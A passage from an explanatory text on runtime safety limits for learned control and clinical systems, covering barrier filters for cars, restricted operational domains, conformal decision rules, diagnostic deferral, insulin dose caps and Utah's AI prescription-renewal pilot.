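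Remote operators see the road through a video link, and a car at 72 km/h travels 6 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. The link can also fail at the same moment as the car. Remote help therefore works best after the car has stopped, for example to confirm that it may drive around a broken-down lorry. Even then, it depends on only a few cars needing help at a time, which was not the case during the San Francisco power outage of December 2025.

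## Tightening limits while the learned controller stays in charge

A Simplex switch takes control away from the learned controller completely, even if the car only needed to slow down. A gentler response leaves the controller driving but shrinks the set of actions it may take. Engineers often do this with a filter between the controller and the car's brakes, motor and steering. The filter changes only commands that would use up the car's safety margin too fast.

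### The control-barrier filter

The filter relies on a control barrier function h(x), which is non-negative when the state x is safe and negative when it isn't. For a car, h can be the spare stopping distance, meaning the clear distance ahead minus the distance the car needs to stop. Many times a second, the filter takes the learned controller's proposed action u_L and finds the closest action u that satisfies a constraint:

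minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x) + m(r).

The left-hand side of the constraint, dh/dt, is the rate at which the spare distance changes. It depends on u because braking shortens the distance the car needs. The constant α limits how fast the car can use up its spare distance. With α = 0.5 per second and no margin, a car with 40 metres to spare may lose spare distance at up to 20 metres per second, while a car with 4 metres to spare may lose it at only 2. The permitted rate falls to zero along with h, so h never becomes negative.

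The margin m(r) grows with r, the monitor's estimate of how far conditions are from the training regime. Once h falls to m/α, the right-hand side is zero and the car may not lose any more distance. With α = 0.5 and m = 5 metres per second, the car keeps 10 metres in reserve.

If the proposed action already satisfies the constraint, the filter does not change it. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) adds a gate that applies the constraint fully near the edge of the safe region and relaxes it further away, so the filter does not interfere when no danger is nearby.

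### Speed limits in fog

For a car travelling at v metres per second with a clear distance d ahead, and the same brakes as in the earlier examples (half a second of delay, then 5 m/s²), the barrier function is

h = d − 0.5v − v²/10.

In steady fog, the limit of visibility moves with the car, so d is constant. At constant speed h is also constant, and the constraint reduces to h ≥ m/α. With no margin, a clear view of 100 metres permits about 29 m/s (105 km/h), and a view of 40 metres about 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). If the monitor calculates that the 40-metre estimate may be 10 metres too long, the car needs a 10-metre reserve and its maximum speed falls to 15 m/s (54 km/h).

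The filter imposes the new limit gradually. When m rises from 0 to 5, a car travelling at 17.7 m/s must first brake at 1.2 m/s² but can brake less as the reserve builds up. Building 90% of the reserve takes about 4.6 seconds, and until then the car is travelling too fast for the worst case. Setting α = 2 and m = 20 gives the same 10-metre reserve and reaches 90% of it in 1.2 seconds, but the car starts by braking at almost 5 m/s², which is a hazard for anyone following closely.

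A stationary obstacle is more demanding than fog because the clear distance shrinks as the car approaches. The constraint then limits acceleration to

a ≤ (αh − v − m) / (0.5 + v/5).

The table gives this limit at 72 km/h with α = 0.5. Negative values mean the car has to brake. The calculation counts the half-second delay as extra stopping distance and otherwise assumes the brakes act instantly.

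| Distance to obstacle | Highest acceleration, m = 0 | Highest acceleration, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 3.3 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² |
| 100 m | 1.1 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 70 m | −2.2 m/s² | −3.3 m/s² |
| 50 m | −4.4 m/s² | −5.6 m/s² |

The Simplex switch in the earlier example did nothing until the gap was 52 metres and then braked fully. The filter starts to require light braking at 90 metres, or at 100 metres with the margin. The learned controller can still steer, and it can brake harder than the filter requires.

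### When no action satisfies the constraint

The last entry in the table is impossible because these brakes can decelerate the car at no more than 5 m/s². A car that had obeyed the filter from further away could end up in that situation only if the margin jumped, for example because the monitor raised r just as the car entered a fog bank.

One common remedy is a slack variable, a heavily penalised number δ that loosens the constraint. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) subtracts δ from the right-hand side and adds 100δ² to the quantity being minimised. The filter can then always find a solution, which in the table's example would be to brake about as hard as possible. But the proof of safety no longer applies while δ is above zero, so a sensible design would switch to the fallback when δ is large.

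Another approach rules the problem out by assumption. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, assume that engineers know a strictest margin that leaves at least one permitted action in every state, so any smaller margin does too. That may be reasonable for a small robot in a maze, but it is a strong assumption for a car, which would need a permitted action for every combination of speed, grip and traffic.

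### Margins that grow with unfamiliarity

The filter needs a way to turn a monitor's score into a margin. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts barrier functions at runtime to account for uncertainty in the system's estimated state. Yun and Azizan focus on unfamiliar inputs. For each held-out example from the training regime, they divide the perception network's error by its uncertainty score, and keep the largest ratio. During operation, they multiply the current score by this ratio to get an error allowance, which doesn't require correct answers for the new conditions.

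They tried two uncertainty scores. One measures the disagreement among five networks trained from different random starting points (a deep ensemble). The other, SCOD, checks whether a single trained network's response to a new input resembles its responses to the training data.

Their main test used a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that had to pass an obstacle to reach a goal. Its network estimated the obstacle's distance and direction from 1,080 laser readings. The network had learned from circular obstacles up to half a metre in radius, but the test used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. Each row gives the results of 1,000 runs with these new shapes.

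| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble detected unfamiliar scans better than SCOD, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.956, but it made the car much less useful because the size of the score matters as well as its ranking. Unfamiliar scans scored about 2.5 times as high as familiar ones with SCOD, and often ten times as high or more with the ensemble. With Yun and Azizan's reported settings, an average unfamiliar scan makes the SCOD filter steer about 25 degrees clear of the obstacle's edge. A tenfold rise in the ensemble's score makes its filter steer about 115 degrees clear, so the car drives away from both the obstacle and the goal behind it.

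Even without a margin, the car got stuck in 18.4% of runs. A filter that picks the permitted action nearest to the controller's output at each moment does not plan a route around obstacles. If the controller's output is repeatedly to drive straight ahead, the nearest permitted action may be to stand still.

The second test used a simulated four-legged robot with a camera. Its network had learned from high-contrast scenes containing a sphere, but the test used a cube in simulated dense fog. Collisions fell from 97% of runs without the margin to none with either score. This robot had no goal to reach, and its controller was designed to steer it into the obstacle, so a filter that just stopped the robot would also have prevented every collision.

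### Adjusting caution after each decision

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do without an unfamiliarity score and adjust the system's caution according to how its past decisions turned out. A single number λ sets how boldly the system acts, with higher values meaning bolder decisions. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

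λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − ℓ(t)).

Here ε is the average loss the designers accept and η is a step size. Adaptive conformal prediction is a special case in which the loss records whether the allowance was too small. The more general rule can adjust a speed or a following distance directly, and it ignores prediction errors that don't affect the decision.

The guarantee needs the system to be "eventually safe". This means there must be some cautious setting λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no more than ε. A car may need several steps because even the most cautious driver can't stop instantly. Under this condition, provided λ doesn't start far below λ_safe, the average loss after t steps (for any t of at least K) is at most

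ε + [(λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K] / t.

The proof resembles the one for adaptive conformal prediction, and the bound also holds through any shift. The average loss equals ε + (λ(1) − λ(t+1))/(ηt), so it can stay well above ε only if λ keeps falling. K steps of cautious decisions stop λ from falling further.

The bound becomes useful only after many steps. With ε = 0.05, η = 0.1, K = 5 and a starting value 0.8 above λ_safe, it is 18% after 100 steps and 6.3% after 1,000.

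The paper's closest test to driving a car on a road is a simulation in which a robot that moves like a car crosses a university campus among pedestrians, whose paths come from a real video. Lekeufack and colleagues reverse the sign of λ for this test, so a higher value keeps the robot further from people, and set a target distance of 2 metres.

| Planner | Time to reach goal | Collision with a person |
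|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes |
| Adaptive conformal prediction (three step sizes) | 24.7–27.2 s | Yes, with all three |
| Conformal decisions, smallest step size | 20.0 s | Yes |
| Conformal decisions, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | No |
| Always at its most cautious | Never arrived | No |

Adaptive conformal prediction did badly because it reacted to every wrong prediction. Even an error about a pedestrian far from the robot's path enlarged the area the robot had to avoid, which often left it with nowhere to go. Some of the recorded pedestrians then walked into the robot.

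In the run with the smallest step size, the robot kept an average of 3.3 metres from the nearest person, well beyond its target, but still hit somebody, so a high average distance does not rule out a collision. In the collision-free runs, it was within about 1.8 metres of someone for a tenth of the time. All of these runs used the same video, start and goal, so they are better evidence of how the method behaves than of how often it prevents a collision.

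In another simulation, a robot picked items off a conveyor belt, and the rule adjusted the belt's speed. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, the average failure rate stayed within the 5% target, and the robot still picked items quickly. The method suits this task much better than traffic because a dropped item does little harm and it doesn't matter if failures come in clusters.

*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) combines this approach with control barrier functions for groups of moving agents. Each agent predicts how nearby agents will move and learns only later whether it was right. The bound on average loss still holds only if a cautious enough setting exists.

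### Restricted operational domains

The limits so far apply to one action at a time. If a sensor fails, the car may also need to change which roads it uses and which manoeuvres it attempts. In the University of Waterloo thesis *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes that the car keep a description of its operational design domain (ODD) in software and restrict the ODD when the car loses a capability. The reduced set of conditions is called a restricted operational domain. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (2018) is the related conference paper.

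*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes how health monitors report the state of the car's components to a manager, which determines the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the car is within these restrictions, and a supervisor chooses the mode of operation, such as an emergency manoeuvre if the car is outside them.

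The table gives some possible restrictions, using the same braking assumptions as before.

| Lost capability | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Forward sensing range falls from 100 m to 40 m | At most 64 km/h, so no motorways |
| Braking falls from 5 to 2.5 m/s² with a 100 m view | At most 76 km/h |
| No sensor covers the left side | No lane changes to the left |

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that under this scheme a car can keep driving after it loses detection range, and may even finish its trip. They also describe a proposal by Koopman and colleagues to divide an ODD into many small domains, each with its own driving style, so that a car on ice would drive more slowly and carefully. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) adds that the capabilities a car needs after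 a fault depend on whether it is meant to keep driving or only to reach a safe stop.

Colwell implemented the design as a proof of concept on the university's research vehicle, which shows that it can be built. Showing that the list of restrictions is complete is much harder, because someone has to work out in advance which capabilities each fault or combination of faults removes, and a fault that the health monitors don't detect triggers no restriction.

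The fault may also put the car immediately outside its restricted domain. At 105 km/h on a motorway, the car needs 100 metres to stop. If its forward range drops to 40 metres, it cannot see its full stopping distance until it has slowed down.

Brettin and colleagues take a stricter approach, developed for cars with a remote driver. Suppose a person steers a car by radio link through a construction site it can't handle by itself. If the link fails halfway, the car is outside its design limits and may not be able to stop safely. They therefore limit the whole system to places where a dedicated onboard system could bring the car to a minimal risk condition without the link. Applied to sensors, this rule would let a car drive on a motorway only if it could still leave or stop safely after losing its longest-range sensor. The car could drive in fewer places when everything works, but a fault would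 not leave it stranded outside its limits.

### Loosening the limits again

Limits should tighten quickly and loosen slowly because tightening too late is much more dangerous than loosening too late. If fog cuts visibility from 40 to 30 metres and the limit doesn't change, a car still travelling at 17.7 m/s would need 10 metres more than it has to stop, and would hit a stationary obstacle at 36 km/h. If visibility then returns to 40 metres and the margin m falls from 5 to zero over 20 seconds instead of at once, the passengers arrive about a second and a half later.

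The update rule in conformal decision theory has this asymmetry, as does the one in adaptive conformal prediction. If designers set the accepted risk level ε to 0.05, the system needs 19 steps without a loss to undo the effect of one step with a loss of 1. A lower ε makes recovery slower.

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann go further and require statistical evidence before any loosening. Their controller starts with the strictest margin. After each step, it measures how far h fell below its model's prediction and checks which of several smaller margins would have covered the shortfall. Each smaller margin has a stake that starts at 1, as in the betting games described earlier. In one of their examples, a step that the margin would have covered multiplies the stake by 1.05, and a step that it wouldn't have covered multiplies it by 0.55, so one failure cancels about 12 successes. The controller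 may consider the smaller margin once the stake reaches 20, which takes 62 successes in a row, or about six seconds at ten steps a second.

Passing the test shows only that a smaller margin was adequate at some point. In a demonstration with synthetic share prices, one margin was adequate when it passed but later became inadequate. The controller therefore also calculates how much the risk could have grown since the test, based on how far the robot's position and commands have changed. If the possible increase is too large for every margin that has passed, the controller immediately returns to the strictest margin. New tests start at regular intervals so that the controller can use fresh evidence to loosen the margin again.

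Data a car collects while driving slowly is weak evidence of how it would handle higher speeds, which is a problem for any scheme that loosens limits. The risk calculation addresses this by including the change in commands, so a record of cautious behavior counts for less when the robot proposes a more aggressive action.

They tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a maze, with 200 runs for each rule. The third column is the share of steps in which h fell faster than the barrier condition allows, which is a warning sign rather than a collision. The last column is the share of runs in which the chance that the margin was too small exceeded 30% in at least one step.

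| Margin | Average time | Steps breaking the condition | Runs over the risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always strictest | 54.4 s | 0% | 0% |
| Loosened on evidence | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Always zero | 48.7 s | 24.9% | not reported |

Quantile tracking is a rule from earlier work on predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead. Like adaptive conformal prediction, it is designed to keep the average acceptable. It was just as fast and broke the condition about as often, but the risk rose too high at some point in most runs. With adaptive conformal prediction, this happened in 99.5% of runs.

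Loosening saved only 6% of the travel time, a small gain for breaking the condition in 7.4% of steps. The method's guarantee is also weak at these settings. With a 30% risk limit, Trakas and colleagues' upper bound on the chance of leaving the safe region reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest possible loosening. The true chance is lower because most breaches do no harm, but a car would need a much smaller risk limit and therefore far more evidence before each loosening.

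For cruder limits, the separate release threshold described earlier is enough. For example, a car could tighten its speed limit when visibility falls below 40 metres and loosen it only above 50. Restricted domains need an even wider gap, because a car can't leave and rejoin a motorway every time a loose connector interrupts its radar. A cautious operator might wait for a technician to inspect the sensor before restoring the full ODD.

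### Limits based on a wrong estimate

The objection to the Simplex switch, that it protects nobody when a measurement is wrong, also applies to these limits. If a camera system reports a clear view of 100 metres when fog has cut visibility to 40, the filter permits 29 m/s, and a car that comes upon a stationary lorry hits it at 88 km/h.

A margin helps only if the uncertainty score rises when the estimate gets worse. The racing-car experiment gives mixed evidence that it does. With SCOD, the true distance to the obstacle fell within the estimated error range only about 21% of the time, and the true direction only 54% of the time. The margins were far too small by the usual standard, but there were no collisions in 1,000 runs.

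The filter probably prevented collisions because it was cautious in other ways. It drew a circle around the whole obstacle, assumed the worst case for how errors affect h, and turned a modest allowance into a wide detour. It also received the obstacle's true radius. The result shows that a rough margin can prevent collisions even when its stated error range is wrong, but the same margin might not work for other obstacles because its size wasn't based on the actual error.

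Errors with a low uncertainty score matter most. When Yun and Azizan calibrated the margin, they left out examples with unusual scores, about 15% of the total, because a few combined a very low score with a real error and would have made the margin enormous. With nearly all the examples included, the car reached its goal in only 28% of runs. The practical version of the filter therefore works partly by excluding cases in which the network was wrong but its uncertainty score was low. Yun and Azizan acknowledge that the filter's safety depends on how reliably the score detects new inputs, and in the runway tests in light fog, such scores often missed a mild change.

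The same objection applies to learning from losses. Both Lekeufack and colleagues and Trakas and colleagues assume that the system can measure what actually happened after each decision. As with the racing-car monitor, one faulty sensor can corrupt both the prediction and the later check, and here the rule would then loosen the limit.

The objection is right about confident errors, but it doesn't rule out limits in general, because a limit can come from a source other than the estimate it guards against. A car can calculate speed caps from radar range, a weather report or a roadside visibility sensor, and use the lowest. It can also apply a flat limit of 54 km/h whenever any source reports fog, which is crude but doesn't depend on the camera's estimate of its own range.

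Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail, so that later stages don't treat a doubtful estimate as a fact. For a speed limit, "unknown" should mean the shortest clear distance that fits the evidence. If the last reliable reading was 60 metres and the car has since travelled 20, only 40 metres of known clear road remain, and the limit keeps falling until a sensor confirms that the road ahead is clear.

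## Limits on clinical systems: withholding advice, deferring and capping doses

A moving car needs a speed and a steering angle at every moment, so a monitor that flags the camera as unreliable has to supply substitute values. Diagnostic software can withhold an answer or refer the case to a doctor. An insulin pump is more like the car because it has to keep operating, and its designers limit how much insulin it may deliver.

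### Refusing an image

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and regular screening prevents most of the blindness it causes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software checks the quality of the photographs before it looks for disease. If the photographs fail this check, staff can retake them. If staff cannot get a usable photograph, the software gives no result and the patient needs an examination by an eye specialist.

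The study behind the FDA's decision, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It obtained usable images from 96.1% of patients.

The 87.2% excludes patients who got no result. In the trial, 23.8% of participants had the disease, or 238 in every 1,000. If the system refuses 3.9% of patients, and they are as likely to have the disease as anyone else, it finds 199 of the 238 cases. If the refused patients never see a specialist, screening finds only 84% of cases, or 69% if the system refuses 21% of patients. Refusal therefore protects patients only if the clinic makes sure that a specialist examines them.

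Rates of unusable images outside that trial vary widely. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of 902 patients, excluded 442 of 2,094 retinal images (21.1%), though not all for poor quality. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders at a community health centre in India judged 50 of 686 eyes (7.3%) ungradable. Some of the variation comes from differing definitions. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, for example, counted an image as ungradable if the two people checking it disagreed.

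The software in the Indian study refused only four eyes. Its quality check had a specificity of 8%, meaning it passed 92% of the eyes that human graders couldn't grade. Of the 50 ungradable eyes, 21 had cataracts, and the software refused none of them. A cataract clouds the eye's lens and blurs the photograph, much as fog blurs a car's camera image, so the check missed a common hazard. A low refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a clinic takes good photographs or the software accepts bad ones.

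The image-quality check matters more with cheaper cameras. A later system from the company behind IDx-DR uses a handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the new system's image-quality component is essentially the one from the original system. It may work well with the handheld camera, but it needs to be tested again because it was developed on a different one.

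### Deferring to a clinician

When an image is readable, the useful comparison is between the software and the person who would otherwise decide. Let L_M(x) be the expected cost of the model's errors on case x, L_C(x) the expected cost of the clinician's errors, and c the cost of the clinician's time. The system should defer when

L_M(x) > L_C(x) + c.

A simple confidence threshold uses only the left-hand side. Suppose every error has a loss of 1 and using the clinician's time has a loss of 0.02. On a blurred scan, the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the clinician 30%, so deferring makes the expected result worse even though the model's confidence is low. On another scan, the model has a 5% chance of being wrong and the clinician 1%, so the system should defer, but a threshold set at 90% confidence would let the model decide.

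To estimate L_C, developers need records of how clinicians did on similar cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that uses the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis from each past case to learn in which score ranges the clinician did better. On records from British breast screening, it cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and would have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested.

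*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies the same idea to scarring of the liver. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. Choosing between them helps most when their strengths differ like this. The combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. According to the paper, showing radiologists an AI result can bias them. A system that shows no result when it defers to them avoids this.

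Neither result shows how clinicians would behave if software chose their cases. They would see a higher share of difficult scans, and might read them more carefully or get tired. Two large breast-screening studies provide evidence from live use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women in Germany. The software labelled scans it rated clearly normal, warned radiologists if they judged a very suspicious one normal, and gave no opinion on the rest. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests. But radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed.

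The Swedish MASAI trial avoided that problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women. Standard practice uses two radiologists for every scan, but the trial's software sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The trial found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. This is good evidence for using a model to direct doctors' attention. But a radiologist still looked at every scan in both studies, while much of CoDoC's estimated saving comes from scans that no clinician would read.

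### Unequal effects of abstention

Abstaining on uncertain cases usually raises a model's average accuracy, but the higher average can hide harm to a smaller group. Among 1,000 patients, for example, 900 might belong to group A and 100 to group B. The model has fewer examples of group B to learn from, and it makes some of its errors on that group with high confidence.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
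|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with an answer for every patient | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Answers withheld as uncertain | 141 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 181 of 1,000 |
| Accuracy of the answers that remain | 96% | 50% | 93% |

In group B, the model withholds 30 correct answers and only 10 wrong ones, so the remaining answers are less accurate than before. A hospital that looked only at the last column would conclude that abstention was working.

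*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an "insidious failure mode". Whether it occurs depends on how each group's correct and wrong answers are spread across confidence levels. Abstention worked well on models that were already equally accurate for all groups, so it is better to equalize accuracy before adding a threshold. However, the paper describes training such models as an open research problem.

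*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) looks at what happens to the person making the decision. In its version of abstention, the software hides its prediction if the prediction's entropy is at or above a threshold τ. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, the entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5. Uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so their members more often get an unaided decision. That could help them, if the clinician is better than the model on those cases. It could also mean a longer wait or a tired doctor, which group accuracy figures for the model would not reveal. Hospitals need to count how often the system defers for each group, and how those patients fare afterwards.

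### Capping insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A pump supplies insulin continuously at a low rate, called the basal rate, and in larger doses for meals. In an automated system, software adjusts delivery after each reading from a glucose sensor under the skin. A dose keeps working for several hours, so the main limits have to apply before delivery.

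The software begins by checking the sensor. A missing reading, an implausible jump or a large disagreement with a fingerstick blood test makes the sensor's value unusable. If the reading passes, a simple controller would calculate a correction dose

u = (G − G*) / S − I,

where G is the measured glucose, G* is the target, S is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin produces, and I is the active insulin, the amount from earlier doses that has yet to take effect. A cap on active insulin adds the constraint u ≤ I_max − I.

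If a patient's glucose is 220 mg/dL, with a target of 120, S = 50 and half a unit of insulin still active, the correct dose is 1.5 units. If the sensor wrongly reads 320, the formula gives 3.5 units, and the four units then active would lower glucose to about 20 mg/dL, which can be fatal. With active insulin capped at I_max = 2.5 units, the pump delivers only 2, and glucose falls to about 95. The cap prevents the overdose even though nothing has detected the sensor error. When glucose really is 320, however, the cap leaves it high for longer. OpenAPS, an open-source system, lets users set this kind of cap directly.

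A further check predicts glucose about half an hour ahead. If glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 1.5 mg/dL a minute, it will reach 65 in 30 minutes, so the pump suspends delivery now. Suspending delivery only once glucose is low would be too late, because insulin from the last hour would continue to lower it.

If the glucose sensor fails, the software can neither calculate a correction dose nor predict low glucose. It then falls back on a conservative basal rate that should be safe without readings. After a set time, it returns the pump to manual control at the user's own programmed rate, and the user has to decide on any corrections.

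### What the Medtronic 670G showed about exits

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, was the first commercial system to raise and lower basal insulin automatically. It could run on its conservative rate for at most 90 minutes. It also left automatic mode after four hours at its maximum delivery rate or two and a half hours at its minimum, because a long time at either limit may mean the sensor is wrong or the pump's tubing is blocked. Users often needed a fingerstick test to return to automatic mode, and the sensor also needed regular calibration.

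Each rule is sensible, but together they put a heavy burden on people who live with the device day and night. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget et al., 2020) followed 92 children and young adults, who spent 65.5% of their time in automatic mode in the first month and 51.2% in the sixth. By then, 30% had stopped using automatic mode. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal et al., 2019) found that a third of 79 patients had stopped using the system within a year, most often because of sensor problems.

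For these patients, the exits were in practice false alarms, even when a real sensor problem had caused them. A safeguard that hands control to a sleeping teenager several times a week is likely to be switched off.

Later systems kept the limits but made them less disruptive. Many use sensors that need no routine fingerstick calibration. Tandem's Control-IQ returns to the user's programmed basal rate after 20 minutes without readings and resumes automatic control by itself when readings return. In a six-month trial by Brown and colleagues (2019), participants used its automatic mode for a median of 90% of the time, and all 112 people assigned to it completed the trial. Medtronic's 780G, the successor to the 670G, can run longer at its delivery limits. Silva and colleagues (2022) reported that 4,120 users spent about 94% of their time in its automatic mode.

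Trial participants get more support than ordinary patients, and data uploaded by current users leave out people who have quit, so these figures make the newer devices look somewhat better than they are. The gap is still large enough that design probably explains much of it.

### Dosing algorithms that adapt or learn

Most commercial pumps run a fixed formula that changes only when the manufacturer updates the software, though some formulas contain settings that adapt to the patient. The 670G re-estimated a user's daily insulin needs from recent days, and the newer iLet starts with only the user's body weight and then adjusts its settings. Since adaptation changes a few numbers within a known formula, engineers can put upper and lower bounds on each one.

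A neural network has no short list of numbers to bound. One cautious option is to train it to imitate an existing controller and then freeze it. Kovatchev and colleagues (2024) tried this with 15 adults in *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*. Glucose stayed in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original algorithm.

In reinforcement learning, the software learns its own dosing strategy from rewards for good glucose levels and penalties for dangerous ones. Letting it experiment freely on patients would be unacceptable, so researchers train it on simulated patients or past records and put a safety layer between the learned strategy and the pump. This layer can apply the cap and the predicted-low check described above to any dose the network outputs. The simulated pancreas in the Neural Simplex study worked on this principle, and control-barrier filters are another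 way to apply it.

Evidence from people is much more limited. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang et al., 2023) tested a learned dosing system on 16 hospital patients, whose average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The study had no comparison group, and hospital patients tend to improve anyway with regular meals and closer attention.

A safety layer that only caps doses also can't prevent underdosing. A network that always delivers too little insulin never exceeds a cap or triggers a suspension, yet several hours without enough insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The layer needs a minimum dose as well as a maximum, and both depend on knowing the true glucose level.

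### Utah's limits that loosen with evidence

Constraints on prescription renewals can be relaxed gradually, with doctors checking every decision at first and fewer later. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. Utah waived legal requirements that would have prevented this, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

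The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's software to renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The list of 192 permitted drugs leaves out insulin, warfarin and lithium, all of which need close monitoring. Not all the permitted drugs are low-risk, since the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, as well as flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

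A patient first proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests the drug requires. It refers the case to a doctor if the dose has changed, the answers conflict or the case falls outside its guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

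Much of this depends on patients reporting their own condition correctly, just as a monitor can depend on an accurate sensor. In May 2026 the state's *Policy Memorandum* examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, later listed changes to the pilot, including improved records requirements and the removal of one drug from the list.

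In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, announced a Utah pilot that goes further by issuing first prescriptions, though only for acne treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes severe acne and that the software can choose only from approved treatment plans. The table compares the two schedules. Nolla's is the company's plan as described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

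| Physician review | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every case, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | 10% of prescriptions |

Nolla has to reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state before it moves to the next stage. Doctronic's testing protocol lists what the company must measure, including agreement with physicians, but sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the medical board that Doctronic must demonstrate safety in the first phase before the second begins, which leaves the state to judge how much evidence of safety is enough.

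In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board.

### The pilot's early results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious when the software had declined to renew for clinical reasons.

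The 97% figure favors the software, because a second opinion could only raise it. The figure implies that the second physician approved about two-thirds of the cases the first had questioned. The first physician may have been too strict, or physicians may often disagree about renewals. The state's slides report that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as with each other. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent evaluation.

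About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents, and Doctronic rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the system benefits patients.

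Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal. The absence of serious incidents is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe on its own. Even if all 250 patients in the first phase would have come to no serious harm without physician approval, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%. Another 1,000 patients without serious harm would lower that upper limit to about 0.24%, or one in 400.

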